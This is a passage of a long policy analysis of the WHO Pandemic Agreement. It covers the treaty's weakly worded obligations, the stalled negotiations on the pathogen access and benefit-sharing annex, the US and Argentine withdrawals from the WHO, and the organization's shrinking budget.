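| Local production | Take measures to spread production more evenly between regions | Only "as appropriate"; no targets |
| National purchasing | Consider setting aside some products for countries in need | No duty to share anything |
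| Supply network | Give priority to sharing products through the network | Only "as appropriate"; the network's structure is undecided |
| Financing | Maintain or increase its own funding for pandemics | Only "as necessary"; no fixed contribution |
| Reporting | Report periodically on what it has done | No penalty for poor performance |

The article on prevention covers both main explanations for the origin of COVID-19. It requires national plans to include measures against the spread of disease from animals to people, as well as training and safety practices in laboratories. States could therefore agree on the article without settling where the virus came from. The plans would not be subject to outside inspection. Germany told the committee that it would have preferred stronger provisions on prevention.

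The article on research requires each government to have a policy on attaching conditions to the public money it gives drug developers, to promote timely and fair access to the products in an emergency. The conditions may include affordable prices, licences for manufacturers in developing countries, and a promise to follow the WHO's plans for dividing scarce products. In 2020 governments mostly used the bargaining power this money gave them to secure early doses for themselves. A finance ministry could now ask for broader access before it signs a funding contract, but a very weak policy would also meet the requirement.

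The production rules have more symbolic than immediate value. Think Global Health, an online magazine, calls them the first commitments in any international agreement to work towards more diverse manufacturing of medical products. They might reduce the world's dependence on a few producers, which hurt COVAX badly when India stopped exporting vaccines. But factories need customers between pandemics, and the agreement only commits states to promoting investment and encouraging international organisations to sign long-term contracts with manufacturers in developing countries.

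The agreement is weakest on excessive vaccine orders and export bans, which did the most harm in 2021. During a pandemic, governments "shall consider" reserving part of their purchases for countries that cannot meet their own needs. They "should avoid" national stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed what they expect to need. They "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate and temporary. Under these provisions, Canada could still have ordered five courses of vaccine per person, and India could still have halted exports.

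A new Global Supply Chain and Logistics Network would estimate demand, help countries to buy products, and coordinate stockpiles and deliveries. The WHO would convene it, but the organisations best placed to do each job would carry it out. This resembles the division of labour in COVAX, except that the network would exist before a pandemic. The agreement does not guarantee the network a budget for purchases.

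The agreement reuses the Coordinating Financial Mechanism from the amended IHR, and contributions remain voluntary. It adds the aim of helping to provide money quickly from the first day of an emergency.

A Conference of the Parties would govern the agreement, with one vote for each state that has joined. It would first meet within a year of the agreement taking effect and would review how the agreement was working every five years. The WHO's Secretariat would serve the conference, but the conference would be separate from the World Health Assembly because states that had not joined would have no vote in it. The conference would need consensus to adopt its budget and financial rules.

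The conference could adopt an amendment by a three-quarters majority if consensus failed, but the amendment would bind only the states that accepted it. For annexes on procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters, the conference may instead decide that an annex binds every party that does not reject it within six months, much as amendments to the IHR do. Disputes over the agreement would go to arbitration only if all the states involved consented in writing. A state could give notice to withdraw two years after joining, and leave a year later.

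### The clause on national sovereignty

Many of Trump's supporters called the treaty a "power grab" by the WHO, as Cullinan reported in 2025. Opponents claimed that the organization would use it to take over national health policy, and some warned that it would order lockdowns and compulsory vaccination.

Article 22 addresses this campaign directly by stating that nothing in the agreement gives the Secretariat, including the Director-General, authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a state's laws or policies. Nor does the agreement let the Secretariat require states to take specific actions, such as banning or accepting travellers, mandating vaccination, treatment or testing, or imposing lockdowns.

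The clause took no power away from the WHO, which could already only advise on such measures. It was meant to reassure governments and voters, and it may have made it easier for some of them to support the agreement. Hungary, whose government was a close ally of Trump, welcomed the agreement and told the committee that it did not infringe on sovereignty. Fico still objected on sovereignty grounds. Two months later, the US health department was still warning of lockdowns ordered by the WHO, this time under the amended IHR.

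The clause limits only what the Pandemic Agreement grants, so states could still give the WHO stronger powers through the IHR. They seem unlikely to do so soon, since they explicitly denied it such authority in the treaty. The campaign failed to stop the agreement, but it led states to write a clear limit on central authority into the text.

### Why the agreement is not in force

No state can sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex, which is to set out how countries share pathogen samples and genetic data in return for vaccines, medicines and money. The April 2024 draft resolution would have let governments start signing within weeks.

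Waiting for the annex probably reassured poorer countries, because richer ones cannot bring the duties on surveillance into force and then lose interest in sharing vaccines. But it also means that a dispute over one part of the system now blocks the other 34 articles. The negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026, but that month the Assembly extended the talks by a year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In November 2026, governments were still aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*.

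Once the Assembly adopts the annex, the agreement still needs 60 ratifications, which often require votes in national parliaments. It takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth, and only for those that have joined. The EU can join in its own right, but it does not count toward the 60 in addition to its member states. The WHO's tobacco convention, which needed only 40 ratifications, took effect 21 months after its adoption in 2003. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification takes about as long, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, more than nine years after the outbreak in Wuhan.

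The agreement is not yet in force, but in the adopting resolution the Assembly urged states to follow its provisions voluntarily if a pandemic emergency came before it took effect. Tedros has twice declined to call the 2026 Ebola outbreak a pandemic emergency, so it is still unknown how governments would respond.

### How much the agreement adds

Matthew Kavanagh, a global health policy researcher at Georgetown University, called the agreement's passage remarkable at a time of rivalry between states. In CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, he said it created new international law, including a framework for sharing technology in emergencies. Think Global Health called it a turning point, with new commitments in areas including local production and public research funding.

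The best argument for this view is the fixed share of products. In April 2021 COVAX held about 1.1 billion of the 8.9 billion doses in confirmed purchases worldwide. A fifth of the 8.9 billion would have been almost 1.8 billion. Timing would have mattered even more, because the WHO would have received part of the output as companies made it, instead of waiting behind buyers who had signed earlier. The contracts would also bind manufacturers, so the WHO would not have to rely on governments' generosity during an emergency. The WHO would also take on a task that belonged largely to Gavi in COVAX, which would be a modest form of centralization.

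Norms can also influence governments without penalties. A health minister can cite a treaty obligation when asking for disease surveillance money, and other governments can ask why a country has not reported on its plans. This pressure works slowly and depends on governments caring about their reputation.

Kavanagh thought rich countries had turned some key requirements into suggestions, and that it was not yet clear whether the new law would have any effect. Think Global Health called the victory "modest" because the duties on financing and technology transfer were not concrete enough.

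This criticism is stronger if we imagine that the agreement had been in force in 2020. The WHO would still have needed China's permission to send investigators to Wuhan. It could not have ordered China to release data on patients, or ordered other governments to act on the emergency declaration. Later that year, rich countries could still have bought vaccines first. The 20 percent share might have changed who was vaccinated in 2021, but an export ban could have stopped a company from delivering doses it had promised. The annex is supposed to make exports easier, but a government facing a surge of deaths at home may not respect it.

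The criticism is more convincing about authority. The agreement would give the WHO contracts to manage and a supply network to convene, but no power to overrule a state. States would take on more duties, but most are loosely worded and none is backed by a penalty. The firmest gain for poorer countries is the share of vaccines, medicines and tests. Its value depends on which manufacturers have to take part, which the negotiators left to the annex.

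## The unfinished annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines

To make a test or vaccine for a new disease, scientists need to study the pathogen that causes it. A physical sample lets them grow the pathogen and check whether a vaccine works against it. Its genetic sequence, the order of the chemical letters in its genes, is often enough to start designing a vaccine, and a laboratory can send it across the world in seconds. The country where the disease appears usually has the sample and the sequence first, but it may be too poor to buy many of the tests and vaccines that companies later make from them.

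Under the PABS annex, countries would quickly share pathogen samples and sequences, and manufacturers that used them would owe products and money in return. Caribbean governments told the negotiators in July 2026 why they wanted such a deal. During COVID-19, they said, the world had shared pathogens and sequences promptly, but small island states had then ended up at the back of the queue for vaccines because they had little buying power. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) reported their statement for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

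### The terms of Article 12

Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement establishes the PABS system and lists what the annex must contain. Countries must share pathogens and benefits "on an equal footing", and all parts of the system must start operating at the same time. The terms must provide legal certainty and fit the aims of the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty that lets countries set conditions on the use of genetic resources from their territory. The benefits include products and annual payments, and may also include training, joint research and licences for manufacturers in developing countries.

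Some of these requirements are hard to reconcile. One sentence of the text the WHO published calls for both "traceability measures and open access to data", and governments could accept it in 2025 without deciding which mattered more.

The most specific term is a target for manufacturers to supply 20 percent of their production to the WHO in a pandemic emergency, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to public health risk and need. The agreement sets no fixed share for a lesser emergency, for which the annex only has to include "options" for access. So even if the agreement had been in force in 2026, it would not have guaranteed Congo a fifth of any new Ebola vaccine.

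If a year's output of COVID-19 vaccine is taken as a round 10 billion doses, 20 percent would be 2 billion. Buyers had already ordered 8.9 billion doses by April 2021. The actual amount would depend on how many manufacturers take part.

| Share of output made by participating companies | Target for the WHO | Minimum donation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 billion doses | 1 billion doses |
| Half | 1 billion doses | 500 million doses |
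| A quarter | 500 million doses | 250 million doses |

COVAX delivered 957 million doses by the end of 2021. If every company had taken part, the WHO would have received about twice as many, and the donated doses alone would have slightly exceeded COVAX's total. But if participating companies had made a total of less than about 4.8 billion doses, the WHO would have received fewer than COVAX delivered.

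The WHO would have received doses from the start, including up to 100 million of the first 500 million from participating companies. It would still have needed money to buy any of these doses that companies did not donate. At a hypothetical price of $5 per dose, 1 billion doses would cost $5 billion, more than the WHO's total revenue in 2020. The other 80 percent of output would still have gone to whoever could buy it first.

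### One virus in two systems

At the negotiators' seventh meeting, in July 2026, South Africa presented the Africa Group's Federated Model and Spain presented the European Union's Hybrid Model. According to Buder in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Geneva Telegram*, both models include a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, existing sequence databases, and legally binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data should be kept, who may use them, and when a company's obligations begin.

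Suppose a hospital in Zambia treats patients with an unknown coronavirus, and a European company wants to make a vaccine.

According to the Africa Group's slides, *The Federated Model* (2026), Zambia's national laboratory would send a sample to a reference laboratory, possibly abroad. The recipient would first accept a standard contract stating the purpose of the transfer. The sample would carry a permanent identifier, which would also be attached to the virus's genetic sequence data. The data would then go to a "sovereign node", a database of Zambia's choice, which could be its own, one serving several African countries, or an international one that followed the same rules. The WHO would run a central catalogue recording where the virus came from and where to find the data, but would hold neither the sample nor the sequence.

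The company would register once with the catalogue, accept a data access agreement, and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. It still could not download the sequence, but would send its analysis to the node, whose computers would run it and return only the results, such as a comparison with related viruses. The node would log every query. If the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, the company would owe the WHO a fifth of its output, half of it free and half at cost, which is stricter than the "affordable prices" in Article 12. A company that broke the rules could receive a warning or lose its access.

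The slides forbid downloads even in an emergency, although Shashikant and Ramakrishnan describe a softer rule that would let the country that supplied a sequence permit them. In response to worries about delay, the Africa Group says a query would take 5 to 30 minutes, as it says is already possible in a European network linking genomic data in 22 countries. But that network handles human genomes, which are private and about 100,000 times longer than a coronavirus genome. A company designing an mRNA vaccine needs the letters of at least one gene, and it is hard to see how it would get them if the raw sequence never left the node. A coronavirus genome has only about 30,000 letters, so a few ordinary comparisons might reveal most of them anyway. The negotiators would have to settle this problem before vaccine makers could rely on the system.

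*The Hybrid Model.* In the EU's slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), Zambia would first choose how much to ask of users, from three options presented as traffic lights:

- Green: the company receives the sample after accepting a shipping agreement, with no duty to share benefits.
- Orange: the company also commits to signing a benefit-sharing contract later.
- Red: the company must sign the contract before it receives anything.

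A laboratory in the WHO network would pass on the sample with an identifier. The sequence would go to a WHO-recognised database, with the same three options. Some of these databases would require users to register, while others would only require them to click to accept terms of use. If Zambia chose green and an open database, the company could download the sequence and start work the same day. Zambia could also bypass the system and make its own deal with the company, because the model is "non-exclusive".

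This approach is much closer to how scientists already work, but its protections for poorer countries are weak. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan point out that the orange option sets no deadline for signing the contract and no consequence for a company that never signs. Outbreaks also cross borders, so Zambia's choice of red would have little effect if a neighbour with the same virus chose green. The Africa Group wants identical rules at every node partly to prevent data from flowing through the most permissive one.

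| | Federated Model | Hybrid Model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequences are kept | Nodes chosen by the supplying country | Databases recognised by the WHO, or elsewhere |
| Downloading raw sequences | Not allowed | Allowed, on terms that vary |
| When a company signs a benefit contract | Before access | Before access, later or possibly never |
| Sharing outside the system | Not allowed for sequences | Allowed |

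The WHO Secretariat presented a third design, which it described as a combination of the members' proposals. Delegates on both sides told Third World Network that the design misrepresented or left out their proposals, and few showed any interest in it.

### How much the WHO should hold

Both models would have the WHO sign contracts with manufacturers and distribute the products. The WHO already has such contracts for pandemic influenza vaccines under a 2011 framework, and the annex would extend this task to other diseases. Even governments that want the treaty disagree about what else should be handled centrally.

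The Africa Group wants a central body to enforce companies' promises, but not to store the data. The WHO would run the catalogue, while the treaty's Conference of the Parties would write the rules. Algeria, speaking for the group, criticised models that "rely on centralised infrastructures" (Cullinan, 2026, *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*). The EU and others have also criticised centralisation, but for the opposite purpose. They worry that a central system would slow access to pathogen data (Cullinan, 2026).

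Both criticisms have some basis. The Federated Model spreads the data among many hosts but makes every user go through one WHO gateway with one set of rules. The Hybrid Model has no single gateway, but it would leave much of the data in a few large databases that poorer countries do not control. One of the best known is GISAID, which scientists used widely for coronavirus sequences. Think Global Health reported in *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* that GISAID had cut off leading research projects without justification, and argued that a multilateral system could not depend on a database that is accountable to nobody.

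The pandemic therefore made many poorer governments want an international body strong enough to get vaccines from drug companies. It also made them more protective of their samples and data, because these were the main things they had to trade. A crisis can increase demand for a central body's help without making states willing to give up their bargaining power.

### The dispute over contracts

In December 2025 more than 80 developing countries proposed standard contracts for everyone who receives samples or sequences through the system. The Africa Group and the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 developing countries, led the proposal. They also wanted manufacturers to pay a subscription, transfer technology, and license their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests to other producers. South Centre complained in its *SC Statement to IGWG5 on WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) that the officers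 running the talks had left these contracts out of their next draft.

The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, told members of the European Parliament in September 2026 that this "transactional approach" was very unlikely to produce good results. He called the annex "ideologically driven" and said it was holding the whole agreement hostage (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). A week later Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

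The EU's own slides include contracts with manufacturers and let a supplying country insist on one before access, so Cullinan's further claim that the EU opposed standard contracts with manufacturers is too simple. The EU had also moved closer to the other side on samples, since its slides put every transfer within the laboratory network under a legally binding agreement. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether every company must accept a duty to share benefits before it gets access.

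The EU's best argument is that a contract produces no vaccines if companies refuse to sign it. At the World Health Assembly in May 2026, it called for a system that encouraged research and led to "a robust uptake by the private sector", according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'*. Drug companies have an interest in milder terms, because a contract under the annex would commit each participating company to giving away at least a tenth of its output in a pandemic emergency. The industry had already asked for technology transfer under the main agreement to be voluntary.

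Developing countries reply that the duties to share benefits must be as binding as the duties to share samples. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (Munoz Tellez and Syam, 2026) argued that the two sides are not on an equal footing if the annex requires states to share samples but lets companies decide whether to take part. Namibia told the Assembly that governments would be writing inequity into international law if the duties on access read "shall" while those on benefits read "options". The fairness argument is strong, and the wording of Article 12 supports it, but it does not show that companies would sign.

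Registration may be easier to settle. Developing countries oppose anonymous access because the WHO would have to find thousands of unknown users and persuade them to pay or share. Some developed countries worry that requiring registration would restrict open data. But according to Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, Germany has often described GISAID, which requires registration, as open access. Pathoplexus, a newer database, reportedly told negotiators that registration did not necessarily conflict with its values. By July, negotiators had also moved towards making the terms for laboratories and recognised databases legally binding, according to *PABS IGWG7 Debriefing of Informals* (2026).

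### When a country has to share

Governments also disagree about when their own obligations should begin. At the eighth meeting, in September 2026, many countries, mostly developed ones, proposed that states notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, and share samples and sequences on request. The EU wanted to stop governments from staying silent on the grounds that a pathogen posed no immediate danger. Ramakrishnan (2026), also writing for Third World Network, reports that other countries wanted to assess the risk first, because their scientists might find a new virus in a remote animal population when no people were infected.

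A 24-hour limit would have been useful in January 2020, when Chinese laboratories had the genome for more than a week before anyone published it. The rule would not have guaranteed earlier publication, because it covers only notification and China might have ignored it. A risk assessment without a deadline would have given officials another reason to wait.

The negotiators had not yet decided which pathogens the system would cover. They had moved towards combining a regularly updated list with criteria for new or unknown pathogens. Most developed countries wanted a definition that could also cover pathogens outside these two groups, while many developing countries wanted a closed definition so that everyone knew the limits of the duties.

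Some developed countries also wanted access to pathogens that might cause an international emergency but not a pandemic, without promising products during such an emergency. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that governments would not accept a duty to share on those terms. Tedros has not called the 2026 Ebola outbreak a pandemic emergency, so a system that promised products only in pandemics would have guaranteed Congo nothing in return for sharing its samples.

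### Whether access gives leverage

Poorer countries' strategy assumes that companies need something they can get only through the system. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), which campaigns for access to medicines, thinks companies often do not. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a note to negotiators, KEI's Love (2026) argued that access to pathogens gives unreliable leverage because countries can share pathogens outside the system and companies can find other sources.

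Recent outbreaks support this argument. Alexandra Finch, who works for an expert panel on pandemic treaties, observed that scientists had shared Ebola and hantavirus sequences on several platforms. One of them, GenBank, lets anyone download data without registering. The United States has also proposed bilateral deals for samples from African countries. *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (South Centre, 2025) urges those countries to refuse.

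Suppose a company expects to sell 1 billion doses at $10 each. Donating a tenth of them would cost it $1 billion in sales. It might accept that if a contract were the only way to get the virus early, but it has little reason to if the sequence is already in a free database.

Love also argued that linking benefits to data impedes scientific collaboration, and that tracing which sequence led to which product may be technically impractical. Developing countries see the same tracing problem and propose to register every user, while KEI would stop relying on tracing.

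Under KEI's alternative, governments would require any manufacturer seeking to register or sell a pandemic product to show that it had a binding agreement with the WHO on access. The duty would apply however the company had obtained the virus. KEI compared this to the recent high seas treaty, under which, it said, governments enforce benefit-sharing when companies file patents or register or sell products. KEI's *De-linking equitable sharing of Pandemic production obligations from access to PABS materials* described the proposed annex as just 160 words long.

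Market authorization is a better point of control, because a company can obtain a sequence elsewhere but cannot legally sell its vaccine in a country without that country's approval. But a government that blocked a vaccine during a pandemic would hurt its own citizens, so the threat to withhold approval is credible mainly if companies have to sign agreements before the emergency. The governments with the largest markets would also have to enforce the rule, sometimes against their own companies, and the United States has left the WHO. Poorer countries would be giving up control over access to pathogens in return for a promise that richer governments would enforce the rule later, and after COVAX they have reason to doubt such promises.

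Pakistan answered the argument about leverage on behalf of the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region at the opening of the ninth meeting, on 2 November 2026. It said that "availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*), and that countries would share quickly and confidently when they could see what they received in return. Algeria, again speaking for the Africa Group, made a similar point about trust and asked the meeting to discuss the Federated Model.

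Lawful access has some value to a company. Strobeyko, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, has noted that more countries have been passing laws that assert control over genetic data from their pathogens. A company that takes a sequence from an open database might later face a claim from the country the sequence came from, and a standard contract could protect the company. Companies also need physical samples for some testing, and samples are harder to copy than data. But legal protection may not be worth a tenth of a company's output, especially if the company expects few countries to sue during a pandemic.

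I think KEI is right that access alone is a weak basis for a promise this expensive. Pakistan's argument supports traceable sharing better than it shows that companies will pay for it. The two approaches are compatible, since an annex could offer legal certainty to companies that join the system and still require any company that wants to sell a pandemic product to have an agreement with the WHO. Governments with large drug industries would have to accept that requirement.

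### The talks from July 2025 to November 2026

The working group on the annex first met in July 2025 and had until the Assembly in May 2026 to finish. The WHO (2026) announced that the group had failed to agree at its sixth meeting, from 23 to 28 March 2026, and would resume from 27 April to 1 May. According to KEI (2026), the draft on 30 April had 7,882 words and 450 brackets marking disputed text, and little of it had consensus.

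The next day, governments agreed that they needed more time and asked to continue until May 2027, or to finish earlier at a special session of the Assembly in 2026 (WHO, 2026). The Assembly approved the extension on 22 May. Colombia wanted the group to open the talks to the public and settle the text step by step, and it had earlier suggested voting on disputed points. The talks stayed closed. In September, Patnaik (2026) wrote in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* that the press had been kept out entirely.

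In July Tedros said many members thought they could finish within the year. The eighth meeting, in September, ended without consensus on the provisions discussed, although delegates on both sides described the mood as calm. Informal talks followed in October.

The ninth meeting ran from 2 to 13 November. At the opening, the Brazilian co-chair announced that Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the last stage of the treaty talks, would be proposed as his fellow co-chair. Tedros told the negotiators that they did not need "a perfect system for all time", only one that worked and that they could improve later. They did not finish the annex, but when the meeting closed, the WHO reported progress and a renewed commitment to have the text ready for the Assembly in May 2027. If governments meet that date, the annex will have taken two years, twice as long as the Assembly first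 allowed.

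## The United States withdrawal, the WHO's budget and the growth of other bodies

The United States was already withdrawing from the WHO when governments began negotiating the annex in July 2025. The US government says it left on 22 January 2026, but the WHO still counts the country as a member.

### How the United States left

Trump signed the withdrawal order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025), he accused the WHO of mishandling COVID-19 and other crises, failing to adopt urgent reforms, and being unable to show independence from its members' political influence. He also objected to "unfairly onerous payments" and complained that China paid almost 90 percent less despite its much larger population.

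The complaint about money is the weakest. According to HHS's *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the United States had recently paid an average of about $111 million a year in compulsory dues and roughly $570 million a year in voluntary contributions. The government could have stopped the voluntary contributions, about five-sixths of the total, without leaving. Dues also depend mainly on the size of a country's economy, not on its population.

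Trump told officials to pause all funding to the WHO, recall American staff from it, and find partners to take over any of its necessary work. He also withdrew the United States from the talks on the Pandemic Agreement and declared that neither the agreement nor the amended IHR would bind the country.

It was less clear how a state could legally leave, because the WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. According to *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* (Cullinan, 2026), the organization's legal officer, Steven Solomon, said the drafters left one out because they thought a universal organization would make the world safer. The United States is the only member that negotiated exit terms. *Withdrawal from Organization on one-year notice* (U.S. Congress, 1948) reserved the country's right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid in full what it owed for the WHO's current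 fiscal year. According to a Congressional Research Service analysis from the first withdrawal attempt in 2020, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the other members accepted these terms, but it is unclear whether a president can use the right without Congress's approval.

The United States met the first condition. The United Nations' formal notice to other governments, *United States of America* (2025), dates the notification to 22 January 2025 and the exit to exactly a year later. But the United States had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025. Cullinan put the debt at $260.6 million in January 2026, and Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* put it at about $280 million that May. The payment condition in the 1948 law mentions only the current fiscal year, so it may not cover all of the debt.

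Secretary of State Rubio and Health Secretary Kennedy announced the exit anyway. In *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health*, they said that the WHO had obstructed the sharing of information that could have saved American lives and then concealed its failures. They dedicated the withdrawal to Americans who had died alone in nursing homes, small businesses ruined by "WHO-driven restrictions", and people harmed by the organization's "inactivity". They also complained that the WHO would not return the American flag from its headquarters because it had not approved the withdrawal.

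The charges that the WHO did too little in January 2020 and too much in April are in tension, though an organization could conceivably do both. However, the WHO had no power to impose restrictions on anyone, and the leaked recordings from that January suggest that its staff lacked the information they are accused of withholding.

The WHO (2026) replied two days later that it regretted the decision, which it said made both the United States and the world less safe. It pointed out that it had recommended masks, vaccines and physical distancing but never lockdowns or mandates, and that governments had made those decisions themselves. This is a good answer to the charge about restrictions. But the WHO was too generous to itself when it added that it had shared everything it knew "rapidly and transparently", because in January 2020 it had publicly thanked China for its speed while its own officials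 complained about delays.

The other members avoided a confrontation. The Executive Board was supposed to advise the Assembly on the withdrawal in February 2026, but only Israel, among the Board's 34 members, commented on it, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). On 21 May a committee of the Assembly agreed, without debate, to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the United States still had not paid its debt. The same decision covered nine developing countries in arrears.

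Losing a vote has little effect on a government that has stopped attending. The decision matters more for the country's legal status, because only a member can lose its vote. Gian Luca Burci, a former legal counsel of the WHO, told Health Policy Watch that the organization had in effect refused to accept the withdrawal until the United States met the terms it had set in 1948 for its own withdrawal.

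Seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave the WHO in 1949 and 1950, and it listed them as inactive members. When they wanted to return a few years later, the Assembly let them do so without a new application after they paid a fraction of their arrears. A future American president could probably bring the United States back the same way.

### Argentina and the vote at the United Nations

Argentina followed the United States in seeking to leave the WHO. The United Nations received Argentina's notice on 17 March 2025, according to AFP's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026), and a year later its foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, announced that the country had left. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* noted that the two governments used much the same language about sovereignty and COVID-19. Unlike the United States, Argentina had never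 reserved a right to leave, so it relied on the general international law of treaties.

At the Assembly in May 2026, Paraguay proposed recognizing Argentina's exit, which would have been the first time the WHO accepted a member's departure. A group led by Norway preferred to leave the matter open. The Assembly adopted a compromise by consensus, taking note of Argentina's notice of withdrawal and stating that no further action was desirable for now. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*, described the compromise as a passive manoeuvre.

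The evidence on membership is therefore ambiguous. The WHO has formally lost no members, but it has lost the money, staff and participation of the United States, its largest funder, and Argentina has in practice left too. The other 192 members remain, and no other large donor has left.

Both countries also opposed a United Nations declaration on pandemics in the autumn of 2026. Governments had expected to adopt it by consensus at a meeting of leaders on 25 September. Fletcher (2026), in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*, reports that the American delegate objected to "divisive ideologies that lack definitional consensus" and to the mention of the unfinished PABS annex. Hacthoun (2026), in the Cuban state agency's report *Argentina, EEUU e Israel contra iniciativa en ONU frente a pandemias*, lists equity, solidarity and access to reproductive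 health services among the disputed terms.

The General Assembly voted on 12 October instead. It adopted the declaration by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against and New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* (2026). The other 35 members did not vote.

The result shows how isolated the American position was, but it is much weaker evidence of support for a stronger WHO. The declaration is not binding. A July draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), welcomed the Pandemic Agreement and the amended IHR but also recognized that states bear the primary responsibility for their people's health. Several governments that did not vote against the text had serious reservations. The EU told the September meeting that the sections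 on overriding patents crossed its red lines. Italy said it supported neither the Pandemic Agreement nor the IHR amendments, because they expanded the WHO's role beyond what its constitution allows. India insisted that the declaration must not prejudge the talks on the annex.

### The pandemic or the election

If COVID-19 caused the United States to leave the WHO, the crisis directly weakened the central body it was predicted to strengthen. If the exit was mainly the result of an election, it is weaker evidence against the prediction, because a different election result might have left the WHO with all of its members and more money than before.

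There is a good case that the pandemic caused the withdrawal. Trump did not try to leave the WHO in the first three years of his first term, but he gave notice within months of the outbreak. Every official explanation since then has begun with COVID-19, and HHS states that leaving had been a priority for the Trump administration since 2020. Without the pandemic, the WHO would have been an unlikely target for a presidential order on the first day of a term, since few American voters had strong opinions about it in 2019.

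But the pandemic did not determine whether the United States would leave, since President Biden withdrew the notice in January 2021, when the outbreak was near its worst. The United States remained a member for four years and contributed $1.284 billion to the WHO in 2022 and 2023, according to Cullinan. The exit would have taken effect in July 2021 if Trump had won in 2020, and it probably would not have happened if he had lost in 2024.

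Trump's wider policy also suggests that he would probably have cut the WHO's voluntary funding even without COVID-19. On the day he ordered the withdrawal from the WHO, he also ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on climate change. *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* (Anderson, 2025) reports that by March 2025 his administration had closed more than 80 percent of the programmes of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. Devex's *Countries adopt political declaration on diseases despite US pushback* reports that the United States also opposed a declaration on diseases such as cancer and diabetes, saying that it promoted gender ideology and abortion.

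It seems most likely that the pandemic turned a general dislike of international organizations into a specific grievance against the WHO, and that the 2024 election gave Trump the power to act on it. Argentina fits the same pattern, since President Javier Milei's government shares many of Trump's views and often votes with his administration. The governments that stayed had lived through the same pandemic, so the pandemic alone probably does not explain the withdrawals.

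The pandemic may also have influenced the elections. It probably hurt Trump in 2020, and anger about inflation, which the pandemic had helped to cause, hurt the Democrats in 2024. Nobody can trace these effects precisely, but the United States' return in 2021 shows that withdrawal was not inevitable. The WHO's largest source of money depended on close elections in one country, and would have done so after any severe crisis.

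### Higher dues and a smaller budget

Over the same years, members agreed to give the WHO more money to spend as it chose. The Executive Board set up a working group on its funding in January 2021. In 2022 members agreed to raise compulsory dues in steps, from 16 percent of the core budget in 2020–2021 to half by 2030–2031 at the latest, according to the WHO (2025). They approved a first rise of 20 percent for 2024–2025. On 20 May 2025, the day they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, they approved another 20 percent rise for 2026–2027.

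The pandemic probably helped bring about the increase in members' contributions. The WHO had identified its reliance on a few donors as a major weakness by 2017, but the last increase before COVID-19 was only 3 percent. Half of the core budget is less than the two-thirds the Independent Panel wanted, but still a large change. Members have to approve each step separately and could stop at any point. Anderson reported that the 2025 increase passed without objection only after tense arguments about regional cuts and how openly the WHO tracked its spending.

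The American exit outweighed the gain. The WHO first planned a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026 and 2027. The Executive Board lowered this to $4.9 billion in February 2025, according to Reuters' *WHO proposing to cut jobs and slash budget by a fifth*. In May, the Assembly approved $4.2 billion, about a fifth below the original plan.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall, because the $5.3 billion was a plan for growth. Including emergency appeals and polio programmes, the new budget is $6.2 billion. The equivalent for 2024–2025 appears to be the $6.8 billion given in eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*, which would make the cut about 9 percent. But a budget is only a target, and in May 2025 the WHO was still $1.7 billion short of it. By January 2026 it had raised three-quarters of the money, leaving a gap of about $1.05 billion.

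The new money is small beside what the United States used to give.

| Source of money | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| American dues, recent average | $111 million |
| American voluntary gifts, recent average | $570 million |
| Extra income from the 2025 rise in dues | $90 million |
| China's pledge, if all of it is new money | $100 million |

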